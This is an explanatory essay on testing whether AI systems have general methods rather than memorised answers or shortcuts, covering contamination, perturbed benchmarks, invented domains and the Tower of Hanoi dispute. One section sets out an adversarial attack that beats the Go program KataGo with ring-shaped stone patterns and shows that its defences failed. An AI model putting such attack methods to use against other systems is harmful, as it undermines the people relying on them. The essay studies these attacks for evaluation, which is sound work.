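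For column addition, this leads to a short test. A column of two zeros reveals the state, because the adder writes 1 if there is a carry and 0 if there is not. The tester needs to try every pair of digits, with and without an incoming carry, followed by a column of zeros to show whether a carry came out. That makes about 200 sums of at most three columns. If the adder works from right to left and has no more than two states, passing all of these tests proves that it can add numbers of any length.

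The short-carry adder would pass the same test, since none of these sums has a long carry. To cover machines with six states, the tester has to try up to four extra columns, each with 100 possible pairs of digits, which increases the test from 200 sums to about 20 billion. A test for five states would add only three columns and still miss the fault.

The proof is therefore only as reliable as the limit on the number of states. Chow meant his method for engineers checking a design against a specification, and he noted that they would have to use their judgement to estimate how many states a correct design might need. Vaandrager and Melse argue that there is usually no sensible way to set a low limit for a black box, because each extra yes-or-no value a machine stores can double the number of states.

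They propose assuming instead that a few inputs are enough to reach any faulty state from the states a tester already knows how to reach. Some existing methods, including Chow's, also work under this assumption. For addition, the same 20 billion sums would cover machines with up to about 200 million states, if the tester could reach every state within four columns of the start or of a new carry. This is a large improvement, but the tests could still miss a fault that only a particular sequence of ten columns triggers.

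Neither assumption is easy to justify for neural networks. A network that stored only a hundred yes-or-no values while it worked could have 2^100 states, and real networks store far more values. A tester also has no general reason to think that a network's faults must appear after only a few unusual inputs.

### Checking a program against its own answers

For some problems, a tester can learn a lot without assuming that the program can have only certain faults. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed how to do this for linear functions, which satisfy f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for every x and y. For example, multiplying by 7 is linear because 7(x + y) = 7x + 7y.

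Their test chooses x and y at random and checks whether the program's answer for x + y equals the sum of its answers for x and y. The tester does not need to know the right answers. A linear function passes every time, and a function that usually passes must be close to a linear one. *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) shows that if a function from strings of binary digits to a single binary digit passes one round with probability at least 1 − e, it agrees with some linear function on all but a fraction e of inputs. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) gives the number of rounds needed as roughly a constant divided by e, however many possible inputs there are.

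The program may still be computing the wrong linear function. For example, a program that always answers 0 would pass every round, since 0 + 0 = 0. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes a second test that catches this by checking whether the answer changes correctly when the input goes up by one.

A program that passes both tests is probably right on most inputs, but the user may need an answer for one of the others. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's solution was self-correction, which Warmbrand illustrates with remainders. Suppose a program gives the correct remainder for at least four-fifths of inputs, and the user wants the remainder when 100 is divided by 7. The user splits 100 at random into two parts, such as 45 and 55, and runs the program on each. The program gives remainders of 3 and 6, which add up to 9, and subtracting 7 leaves the correct answer, 2.

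The full method chooses the parts from a large range so that each part, taken alone, is equally likely to be any number in it. Each of the program's two answers is then wrong at most one-fifth of the time, so both are right at least three-fifths of the time. The user can make a wrong final result as unlikely as they like by repeating this with new splits and taking the most common result. This works even if the program always gets 100 itself wrong.

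Testing and correction take a modest amount of computation. For multiplying whole numbers, about 4,250 rounds of testing give a 95 per cent chance of rejecting any program that is wrong on at least one pair in sixteen. If the program is wrong less often than that, 36 rounds of correction give the right product for any chosen pair with a probability of at least 95 per cent.

This guarantee is much stronger than the rule of three, because it applies to each input and not only to the average. But it holds only when the answer to any question can be worked out from the answers to random ones, so MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions* limits the approach to certain classes of functions. The approach would be pointless for addition, since combining the parts requires an adder that the user already trusts. There is also no obvious way to answer a question about a poem by combining the answers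 to random questions about other poems. Even where the approach works, the guarantee covers the program and the correction procedure together, and the program alone may still have no general method.

### Exams as tests of limited misunderstandings

School exams are finite tests too, and they work only if pupils' possible misunderstandings are limited. Mancoridis and colleagues make this assumption explicit. F_h is their term for the set of interpretations of a concept, right or wrong, that people might have, and F_l is the set that language models might have. A keystone set is a minimal set of questions for which only the correct interpretation in F_h gives all the right answers.

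If children subtracted only by the correct method or one of the two bugs described earlier, 52 − 38 would be a keystone set on its own, because each of the three gives a different answer. Mancoridis and colleagues use the example of a person who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, when the middle line should have 7. All of this person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, so a teacher needs to see only one or two to find the mistake.

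A keystone set is a set of questions that someone can answer correctly throughout only if they interpret the concept correctly. The main result of "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" is that keystone sets for people are also valid for language models if F_l, the set of ways models can interpret the concept, is the same as F_h, the set of ways people can. If the two sets differ, a model might answer every question in a keystone set correctly and still have a wrong interpretation. The paper calls this "potemkin understanding", after the fake Potemkin villages.

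The reasoning is correct, but the condition is stronger than necessary. An exam can be valid for a model that has misunderstandings no person has, as long as each one leads to at least one wrong answer in the keystone set. An exam for people could therefore happen to be valid for a particular model, and a tester can improve it by adding questions aimed at faults that only machines are likely to have.

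It is harder to say whether people's misunderstandings are as limited as the argument requires. Mancoridis and colleagues call them "predictable and sparse", but they support this with examples, not a count. They also compare models with people qualitatively, by giving examples of mistakes that, in their view, a person who understood the concept would not make.

In subtraction, researchers have come closer to measuring the set of mistakes people make, by collecting errors from thousands of students. The result supports the claim that people's mistakes are predictable. It is less clear that they are few, because errors can combine, and 110 basic errors make 5,995 possible pairs. Using such a list to justify a test is also somewhat circular. The researchers found the errors in answers to a limited number of problems, so a misunderstanding that affected none of those problems would not be on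 the list. With people, though, testers can also rely on many years of seeing how pupils who pass an exam later use what they learned.

Even if human misunderstandings are limited, a particular exam may not contain a keystone set. A keystone set is defined as one that nobody can pass without understanding the concept, so it takes evidence to show that a real exam contains one. The tests that Benny passed with his wrong rules for decimals clearly did not. Asking a student to define the concept may not be enough either, since people can memorize definitions. Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a teacher might want to see a student use the quadratic formula a few times before deciding that the student understands it.

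The framework is also harder to apply to machines, because it assumes each system has one fixed interpretation. A language model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, and Mancoridis and colleagues found models whose judgements contradicted examples the models themselves had produced. Such a model could pass a keystone set once and fail it the next time.

The set of possible machine misunderstandings is also much less familiar than the human one. Taken literally, F_l covers every possible language model, including one deliberately trained to compute quus, so no finite exam could be valid for all of them. A more useful version would include only the misunderstandings that models of a certain design and training are likely to acquire. Some of these may be human mistakes picked up from human writing. Others come from the way the models work, such as having to write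 the first digit of a sum before working out the carries. Researchers can list such faults, as they have for children's subtraction, but developers replace their models far more often than children change the way they learn, and a new model may have faults not on anyone's list.

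## How are new instances designed to expose memory and shortcuts?

A tester who doesn't know a system's faults can still guess the likely ones and, for each, write instances that a system with that fault would get wrong. A language model, for example, may have seen a question before, may have learned a shortcut that works on most questions of that kind, or may know a procedure only in its usual form.

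### Why published tests stop being new

Developers train language models on text from the web, which can include the questions and answers of published tests. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may answer from memory, like the table adder, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on other instances.

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination by deliberately training models on test problems. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes models trained on web text mixed with different numbers of copies of MATH, a set of mathematics problems. Scores rose with the number of copies and with the size of the model. Even one copy lowered the models' loss, a measure of how badly they predict text.

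Holding back some of a benchmark's questions does not fully solve the problem. According to *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026), training a model on duplicates of some of the questions also improves its score on the held-back ones. Part of this gain may be real learning, just as a pupil who practises on past papers learns some mathematics. But practice on one benchmark's style of question may not help much with another's.

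Testers can generate new instances with a program or keep their questions private. A developer who has the program, however, can train a model on thousands of similar instances. Private questions avoid this problem while they stay private, but other researchers can't check them for mistakes. Neither kind of test is likely to stay hard for long. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes new benchmarks as created and solved "with clockwork regularity".

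### Changing names and numbers

Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as he did on Friday. He ends up with 190 kiwis. A tester can turn this problem into a template by replacing the name, the fruit and the first two numbers with variables. The answer is always three times the first number plus the second, so if Mia picks 31 plums on Friday and 47 on Saturday, she ends up with 140.

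A model that has only memorized the answer "190" will fail the problem about Mia's plums. But a model that has learned which calculation goes with the wording will pass, even if it can't solve a problem with a different structure.

For *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made templates from 100 problems in GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems, and generated 50 variants of each. They tested 25 models, most of which did better on the original problems than on the variants. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. They suggested that the original problems may have leaked into the training data, and also hypothesized that the models were imitating reasoning steps from that data instead of reasoning logically.

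Part of their evidence was that scores varied between sets of 100 variants, by more than 12 percentage points for one model. Luck alone could explain this. If a model had an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly, its best and worst scores on 50 such sets would typically differ by about 18 points.

The drop from the originals to the variants is also less certain than it first seemed. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others, and only eight showed a significant change. They also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although the 2024 paper had said the range did not increase significantly. Once they allowed for the size of the numbers, the change remained significant for four of the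 eight.

A model that fails because the numbers are larger lacks a general method for arithmetic, which is a different fault from misunderstanding the word problem. Długosz and colleagues found no explanation for Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B except that the models were repeating patterns from their training data. The other twelve models may also have got slightly worse. With only 100 original questions, chance can easily move a score by four points, which could hide a small drop.

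A tester can also keep the numbers and change how the problem is presented. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, reworded the same 100 problems, added spelling mistakes and changed the layout. OpenAI's o4-mini is a reasoning model, meaning it was trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It got 98 per cent of the original problems right and scored between 96 and 99 per cent on the altered ones, on a measure that gives more weight to heavily altered problems. Microsoft's small Phi-4-mini fell from 72 to 47 per cent when the problems contained spelling mistakes. These alterations show whether a model depends on the exact wording, but they can't rule out memorized answers, because the answers stay the same.

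### Adding an irrelevant fact

The kiwi problem comes from a second test by Mirzadeh and colleagues. Their version adds that five of Sunday's kiwis "were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 190, because the smaller kiwis count too. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B subtracted the five and answered 185.

Adding a remark with an irrelevant number to a school problem tests whether a model just uses every number in the question, a shortcut that works well on ordinary problems. A model that passes isn't relying on that shortcut alone, but it may have learned to ignore only certain kinds of remarks, such as those about size.

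Scores in the 2024 test fell by up to 65 per cent. In a follow-up experiment, most of the models did no better when given eight worked versions of the same question with the irrelevant clause left out.

Tempting but clearly irrelevant facts are hard to write. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated the test in March 2026 with GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their questions with irrelevant facts, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones, of which 945 were usable. Some of the added facts were relevant. One said that three of a basketball player's baskets had been confirmed as worth two points rather than three, which plausibly changes the total. GPT-5.5 then checked the questions and classed only 117 of the added facts as truly irrelevant.

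On the unfiltered questions, scores fell about as much as they had in 2024. On the 117 that passed the check, they fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of these drops was statistically significant. The test used the version of GPT-4o available when the original paper came out, so its much better results on the filtered questions cannot be due to progress in AI. It probably did better because many of the unfiltered questions were ambiguous.

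This weakens the original conclusion but doesn't refute it. A set of 117 questions is too small to reveal a drop of a few points, and a filter that removes every doubtful fact may also remove the irrelevant facts most likely to mislead. The kiwi problem seems fair, since it asks how many kiwis Oliver has, and small ones count toward the total.

Golsefid also added irrelevant sentences to the 100 problems. The scores of o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, but GPT-4o mini's fell from 89 to 68 per cent. When a question rested on an impossible premise, all three models pointed out the problem only 7 or 8 per cent of the time and otherwise usually calculated an answer. The instruction to give a number may have contributed to this. But under the same instruction, the models usually pointed out when a question left out essential information, so the instruction is probably not the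 whole explanation.

### Changing the rule

Base nine uses only the digits 0 to 8, and a column carries when its sum reaches nine. To add 36 and 47, we first add 6 and 7 to get thirteen, which is one nine and four, so we write 4 and carry 1. The next column is 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84, whereas in base ten it would be 83. The method is the same as in school addition, but memorized decimal sums give the wrong answer.

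In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used this design for 11 kinds of task. They asked models to add in unusual bases, write programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero, and judge chess openings after the knights and bishops had swapped places. A model might fail such a task because it ignored the new rule, so they also asked simpler questions to check for this. In base nine, for example, they asked which number comes after a given one, such as 20 after 18.

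The models tested, including GPT-4, mostly did better than chance under the changed rules but clearly worse than under the usual ones. According to The Decoder's *Language models like GPT-4 memorize more than they reason, study finds*, GPT-4 scored over 95 per cent on addition in base ten but under 20 per cent in base nine.

Such a large gap suggests that GPT-4's success depended heavily on something specific to base ten. GPT-4 may still have had a general method for decimal addition, because a method can work for every pair of decimal numbers without working in other bases. Many adults who add well would also make mistakes in base nine at first. A failure on a changed rule is therefore best read as evidence about a wider class of problems, in this case addition in any base.

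A model can also reach a correct answer in more than one way. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) prints some models' answers to 66 + 50 in base seven, where the correct sum is 146. One answer was 116, the decimal sum. Among the correct answers, some added the columns directly in base seven, while others converted the numbers to decimal, added 48 and 35 to get 83, and converted back. Both methods work for all numbers, but the second requires carrying only in base ten, so a tester can't tell from a correct answer alone whether a model can carry in a new base.

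Smaller models from 2025 still had trouble when rules conflicted with what they had learned. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent when questions set rules that contradicted known facts, and a 3-billion-parameter model's fell from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent. Much larger models may do better.

### Making the instances larger

Long sums rule out a table of stored answers, but exposing the adder that handles only short carries also requires sums with long carries. Word problems can be made larger by adding steps. In one example from Mirzadeh and colleagues, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. If the price drops to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, the call costs $24. Adding a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10 reduces the cost to $18.

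Every model they tested did worse as they added clauses like these, and each added clause usually lowered the score by more than the last. They took this as support for their view that the models were matching patterns. But occasional slips would also make longer problems harder. A system that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time would solve about 90 per cent of five-step problems and 67 per cent of twenty-step problems. A constant rate of slips would not make the drops grow, because each further step would lower the score by slightly less than the last. The growing drops therefore need another explanation, but it may just be that the later clauses added more steps or harder ones.

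Counting is a simpler test of size. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that models' counting broke down above a certain limit, even when they were allowed to reason at length. They still gave 80 correct answers above the limit, but in 30 of these cases the visible reasoning contained no count. Some developers show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so a few of the models may have counted in the part that was not shown. But a correct total for a long list may also be a good estimate.

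Wrong answers to large instances are harder to interpret. Researchers found this in a dispute over the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disc.

### Inventing a new domain

A tester can go further and make up a domain that should not appear in any training data. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, described the rules of made-up languages to several language models without showing them any examples of correct output. In one task, the models had to translate between two invented systems that used the same endings for different tenses:

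| Tense | Ending in the first system | Ending in the second system |
|---|---|---|
| Past | -qw | -jx |
| Present | -jx | -kz |
| Future | -kz | -qw |

A model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. The full task combined about 15 rules, including rules for word order and kinship terms. All the models' translations were closer to the correct one than random strings were, and Qwen3 sometimes produced the exact translation when allowed to reason first.

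Zimmerman and colleagues also checked whether models were just repeating unusual text from their instructions. They listed rare pairs of letters and asked for either an ordinary English story or a story in a language built from those pairs. The rare pairs made up 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical English story and 57 per cent in its typical story in the invented language. The model's use of the pairs therefore depended on the task it was given, not just on their presence in the instructions.

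A second translation task used mainly numbers and punctuation marks, and the correct answer shared no characters with the instructions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 typically scored 0.65 when it reasoned first, GPT-4o scored 0.06, and two other models scored 0. The models could follow new rules, but most did much worse when the symbols were unfamiliar.

An invented language rules out memorized answers, but it still has tenses, families and word order, which models know from real languages. The results are good evidence that some models can apply a described rule to symbols they have not seen used that way, but they do not show that the models do so reliably.

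In *Beyond Memorization*, Shelat, Raval and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test using finite-state machines, which read a string one letter at a time and end in a state that means either "accept" or "reject". One familiar exercise is to design a machine that accepts exactly those strings of *a*s and *b*s in which the third letter from the end is *a*. GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash all solved it. All three failed a new version in which the fourth letter from the end had to be *a* and *bb* could never come before an *a*. Gemini's machine accepted *aaa*, which is too short to have a fourth letter from the end.

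The models did well on 90 exercises whose solutions were available online, but much worse on 180 new ones:

| Model | Familiar exercises | New exercises |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2% | 20.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | 89.5% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0% | 29.3% |

The models also answered all 50 questions about definitions and basic facts correctly, so a lack of textbook knowledge did not cause their failures. But novelty may not explain the whole drop, because many of the new exercises were also difficult. Shelat and colleagues rated 74 of the 180 as hard. A program had generated 120 of the 180 from random machines, and the resulting descriptions were often long and deeply nested. A fairer comparison would match familiar and new exercises for difficulty.

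Gemini's score on the new exercises also depended on the prompt. It rose from 29 to 54 per cent when the instructions told Gemini to explore four standard methods of construction, so the first score understated its competence.

The two studies draw nearly opposite conclusions about abstraction, but their results are compatible. Zimmerman and colleagues looked for any clear sign that a model was following the rules, including partly correct translations. Shelat and colleagues counted a machine as correct only if it passed all their checks. A model that follows most of the rules most of the time would look capable in the first study and incapable in the second.

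### Testing one rule ten times

Having many instances of each rule makes it easier to study how strict a test is. In an ARC task, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one example, the objects inside a yellow rectangle turn green while those outside stay red. ConceptARC, a 2023 set of these tasks, has ten for each of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside".

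In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) describe a program that generates new tasks for the same concepts. The program combines a layout, which determines what is in the grid, with a rule for selecting objects and an action to perform on them. They used it to make ConceptARC-100, a set of 1,600 tasks, 100 for each concept. Each task has three worked examples and ten test inputs. They reviewed every task by hand and corrected the 6.2 per cent that were inconsistent or ambiguous.

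The ten inputs help expose partial rules. For example, a solver might recolour everything that touches the yellow rectangle, and get the right answer whenever the objects inside touch it. A solver using this rule could easily pass one test input, but probably not ten varied ones.

Mondorf and colleagues tested eight open-weight reasoning models. Qwen3.5-27B did best, solving 63.48 per cent of the test inputs on average. It solved at least one of the ten inputs in 93.21 per cent of tasks, but all ten in only 23.17 per cent.

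These figures suggest that the model fully solved some tasks and partly solved others. It would have solved all ten inputs in about 1 per cent of tasks if it had an equal and independent chance on every input, and in about 63 per cent if it had either known a task's rule perfectly or failed on every input. The model probably found a rule that worked throughout on some tasks, while on many others it either had a partial rule or applied the right one unreliably. The scores can't distinguish a partial rule from an unreliably applied one, because a single wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

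In 68.88 per cent of tasks, at least one of the models solved each of the ten inputs, so most of Qwen3.5-27B's failures were on inputs that could be worked out from the examples. A few of the inputs might still have been impossible to work out.

The best model scored 83 per cent on tasks about the centre of a grid, but only 33 per cent on tasks that required counting and 36 per cent on tasks that required deciding whether objects were the same or different. The study did not include closed models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, so these results are not direct evidence about them.

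Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the three examples for each task, and it solved all ten inputs in only 2 per cent of tasks. When they trained it on 24 examples for each task, it solved all ten in 58.3 per cent. Three examples were too few for this network to learn the rule, although they may be enough for a person to see it.

The eight reasoning models averaged 54 per cent on the original ConceptARC tasks and 31 per cent on the new ones. Contamination could explain part of this gap, because the original tasks have been public since 2023. The new tasks may also be harder. For instance, the answer to an original counting task was usually a set of separate bars, whereas the new counting tasks require drawing coloured stripes over the input grid.

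Mondorf and colleagues then examined which tasks produced similar activity inside the models. For each task, they recorded a model's activity just after it read the third example and averaged it over eight different sets of examples. They compared each task's activity with that of two other tasks, one with the same action and one with a different action, and checked which was closer. By chance, the task with the same action would be closer half the time.

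In Qwen3.5-27B, the task that shared an action was closer 73.4 per cent of the time at the layer where this effect was strongest, compared with 64.5 per cent for tasks that shared a concept and 62.5 per cent for tasks that shared a layout at the same layer. The figure for actions fell only to 71.6 per cent in comparisons of visually similar tasks, so similar-looking grids alone did not explain the grouping. The model's activity therefore grouped tasks more by operations, such as recolouring, removing or moving objects, than by concepts such as "inside and outside".

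This is evidence that the model represents something more general than individual grids. But Mondorf and colleagues point out that the finding is a correlation, and they have not shown that the model uses this grouping to produce its answers. A model could also recognize that a task involves recolouring without working out which objects to recolour, which would fit with this model's failure to solve all ten inputs in most tasks.

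### Searching for the worst case

All these designs require the tester to guess what might go wrong. A tester can instead search for inputs that make the system fail, for example by training a second program to find them.

The best-known example comes from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human, by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned to let KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the attacker's groups, and then to surround the ring. KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late to save its stones. Amateurs could beat the attacker, but its strategy also worked against other strong Go programs, and a skilled human could learn to use it without a computer's help.

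The attack showed that KataGo's method for telling whether a group of stones was safe failed on large rings, which seldom occur in ordinary games. KataGo had played an enormous number of games against itself and judged most groups extremely well, so it would have been reasonable to conclude that its method was general. Testing it on more ordinary games would probably not have revealed the failure, just as random sums seldom reveal the short-carry adder's fault.

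Tom Tseng and colleagues later tested three defences: a version of KataGo trained on positions with such rings, another put through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a third built with a different type of network. Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but newly trained attackers still beat all three. Learning to handle the known examples had not given the programs a method that worked for every ring.

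A repeatable failure found in this way is strong evidence that a system lacks a general method, because a random slip would not keep happening in the same kind of position. But a search that finds no failures may have been too short or covered the wrong cases. This kind of search also does not measure how often the system fails in normal use, because it targets unusual cases. Measuring that rate requires a random sample of the questions the system will face.

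## When does a wrong answer show that the general method is missing?

A single wrong answer doesn't prove that a system lacks a general method, even though such a method gives the right answer to every instance, because wrong answers have other causes too. Suppose a scanner reads a child's answer to 36 + 59 as 85. The child may not know how to carry, or may know how but have forgotten to this time. The child may have misread the question as 36 + 49, for which 85 is correct, or may have written 95 so untidily that the scanner read the 9 as an 8.

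When a child gets an arithmetic problem wrong, the general method is missing only if the child doesn't know how to carry. The error could also come from a slip, a limit of the test format, or a misread question. A tester can check for each of these by changing one thing and seeing whether the error goes away.

### Telling the causes apart

A slip usually disappears when a child does the sum again. A child who never carries will get 36 + 59 wrong again, and will also write 65 for 27 + 48. Repeating the same question is a weaker check on a machine, because some systems always give the same output for the same input. New numbers that need the same step are a better test. To find the cause of GPT-6.1 Sol's three errors on long sums, for example, a tester could set new sums with equally long runs of carries in the same places. If the model fails wherever those runs occur, it is probably using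 a shortcut.

To check whether the format caused a wrong answer, the tester keeps the problem the same and changes how the system receives it or must answer. Language models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, compare this to a problem of perception, because a model may receive the word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to the letters. If that is the cause, the model should do better when the word has spaces between its letters.

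The way a system has to answer can also cause errors, as when a model states the right rule for a grid puzzle but draws the wrong grid. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, told 15 models to put their answers between two markers so that a program could score them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this 47 per cent of the time. When the markers were missing, the program scored the whole response, including any working, so an essay of the right length could fail for being too long.

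Someone who misreads a question often gives the right answer to a different one. Grzankowski and colleagues mention the Moses illusion, in which people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark readily answer "two" without noticing the error, though asking them who built the Ark would show that they know it was Noah. A tester can check for a misreading by asking the system to restate the question, or by asking something easier that depends on the same reading. Wu and colleagues did the latter when they asked which number comes after 18 in base nine.

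Vasileva gave partial scores for near misses, so a 48-word text scored 0.96 when the instruction asked for 50 words. A model that comes this close has probably understood the instruction but failed to follow it exactly.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

All four causes came up in a dispute that began in June 2025, when six researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, chose four puzzles that a tester can make larger without changing the rules:

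- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of discs from the first of three pegs to the third, one disc at a time, and never puts a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves.
- In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers in a row swap sides by sliding into the empty space or jumping over a checker of the other colour. This takes at least (n + 1)^2 − 1 moves.
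- In River Crossing, n actors and their n agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks, moving only the top block of a stack.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Each had 25 attempts at every size, and a simulator checked every move. All the models did well on small puzzles but solved almost none beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight discs. The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, then began to write less near the point of collapse, even though they were mostly far below their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve planning problems.

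They also put the solution method in the prompt for the models to follow, but the collapse came at about the same puzzle size. A system that fails only because it doesn't know the method should improve when given it, so this result suggests the models had trouble carrying the method out. The models may also have known the method already, since the Tower of Hanoi is a famous puzzle. To check this, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which is less familiar, and again found no real improvement.

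The best-known reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), most of which was written by the language model Claude Opus. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people. The test had included these unsolvable puzzles and counted every response to them as a failure. Impossible questions can be useful if the tester knows they are impossible. Vasileva deliberately wrote 444 of them and excluded them from the models' main scores.

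Lawsen also found that the Blocks World prompt asked for the shortest solution, while the simulator accepted any valid one. The shortest solution is much harder to find, so a model that followed the prompt was working on a harder problem than the test required.

The objection about output limits was less successful. Lawsen first calculated that the models would run out of space at six or seven discs, close to where they collapsed. The calculation assumed that the models rewrote the whole list of moves after each move. Commenters noticed that they did not, and the corrected limit was 12 or 13 discs, well above the point of collapse. Lawsen then argued that models cut long answers short before they have to, and cited a response that had stopped "to avoid making this too long".

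Lawsen asked four models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs. The models were nearly always right, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues answered these objections in a revised version, which dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 discs and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. The models still failed on smaller puzzles. With 8 discs, the first wrong move came at about move 40 of 255, and with 10 discs it usually came within the first 100 of 1,023. Abbreviated answers can't explain these failures, because a response that only stops early contains no wrong move. On the program, they replied that standard solutions are probably in the models' training data, and that they wanted to test whether a model could work through the steps itself.

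The critics were therefore right about some of the puzzles, but their objections don't explain the failures on small ones. It is still unclear whether those failures were slips or came from a missing method.

### How quickly slips add up

A solver who knows the method but sometimes slips can be expected to fail on large puzzles. If each move is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finishing n discs without a mistake is p^(2^n − 1):

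| Discs | Moves | 99.99% accuracy per move | 99.9% per move | 99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 99.7% | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 97% | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 90% | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 66% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 4% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so it roughly squares the chance of success. As discs are added, a high chance of success stays high for a while and then falls steeply. A sudden collapse therefore does not prove that the solver lacks the method.

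DeepSeek-R1's results fit this calculation. It solved 18.2 per cent of the puzzles with 8discs, which implies 99.3 per cent accuracy per move. At that rate it should solve about 3 per cent of the puzzles with 9 discs, or less than one in 25 attempts, and its accuracy did collapse at 9 discs.

Shojaee and colleagues argued that DeepSeek-R1's failures were not just slips caused by random token choice. When they removed the randomness, the model collapsed at 8 discs, slightly earlier than before. Randomness was evidently not the main problem, but a system can also miscalculate without it.

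Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results are harder to explain by slips alone. It was almost perfect with 5 discs. If that means at least 95 per cent of attempts, its accuracy per move was at least 99.8 per cent, and at that rate it should have solved about two-thirds of the puzzles with 8 discs. But almost none of the solutions in its reasoning were right at that size, so its error rate per move must have risen with the number of discs. This could mean that its method worked only for small stacks, but keeping track of more discs may also be harder, and its shorter reasoning on large puzzles may have led to more slips.

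The same model failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and typically made an illegal move after about four. No single error rate per move could explain both this failure and near-perfect runs of 31 moves in the Tower of Hanoi. A solver with a general method for searching should manage 11 moves, even though River Crossing requires a search and the next move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. Of all the results Shojaee and colleagues report, this one points most clearly to a missing method. They suggest that the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

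Other researchers later had language models complete very long Tower of Hanoi runs by splitting the task into small steps and checking each one. To see why this can work, suppose a model gets each move right 99.99 per cent of the time, which gives it a 4 per cent chance of finishing 15 discs. If it answers three times independently for each move and the majority decides, the majority is wrong about three times in 100 million, and the chance of finishing rises to 99.9 per cent.

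Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but it would not help a model that lacked the rule for a move, because the model would keep giving the same wrong answer. Success when each step is checked is therefore good evidence that the model could do each step. It is weaker evidence that the model had the whole method, because the people who split the task chose the steps and the information to pass between them.

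### Humanity's First Exam

The Tower of Hanoi requires long answers, which makes slips likely. A test of short, easy questions makes them less likely, and a tester can repeat each question to see whether an error returns. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, Google DeepMind, November 2026) is a test of this kind, with 544 prompts that most people find easy, in 136 families of four. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

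Each family has a seed prompt and three variations, which change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that a model gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers are right, four on each of the four prompts. But the researchers ran each prompt six times, so the published figure presumably estimates how often four of the six runs would all be right.

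The best five of the 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent of prompts correctly on a single attempt, and 100 per cent on a lenient measure that requires only one success in four attempts. But they passed only 80.5 to 92.4 per cent of families, averaging 85.8 per cent. The weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6 per cent of families.

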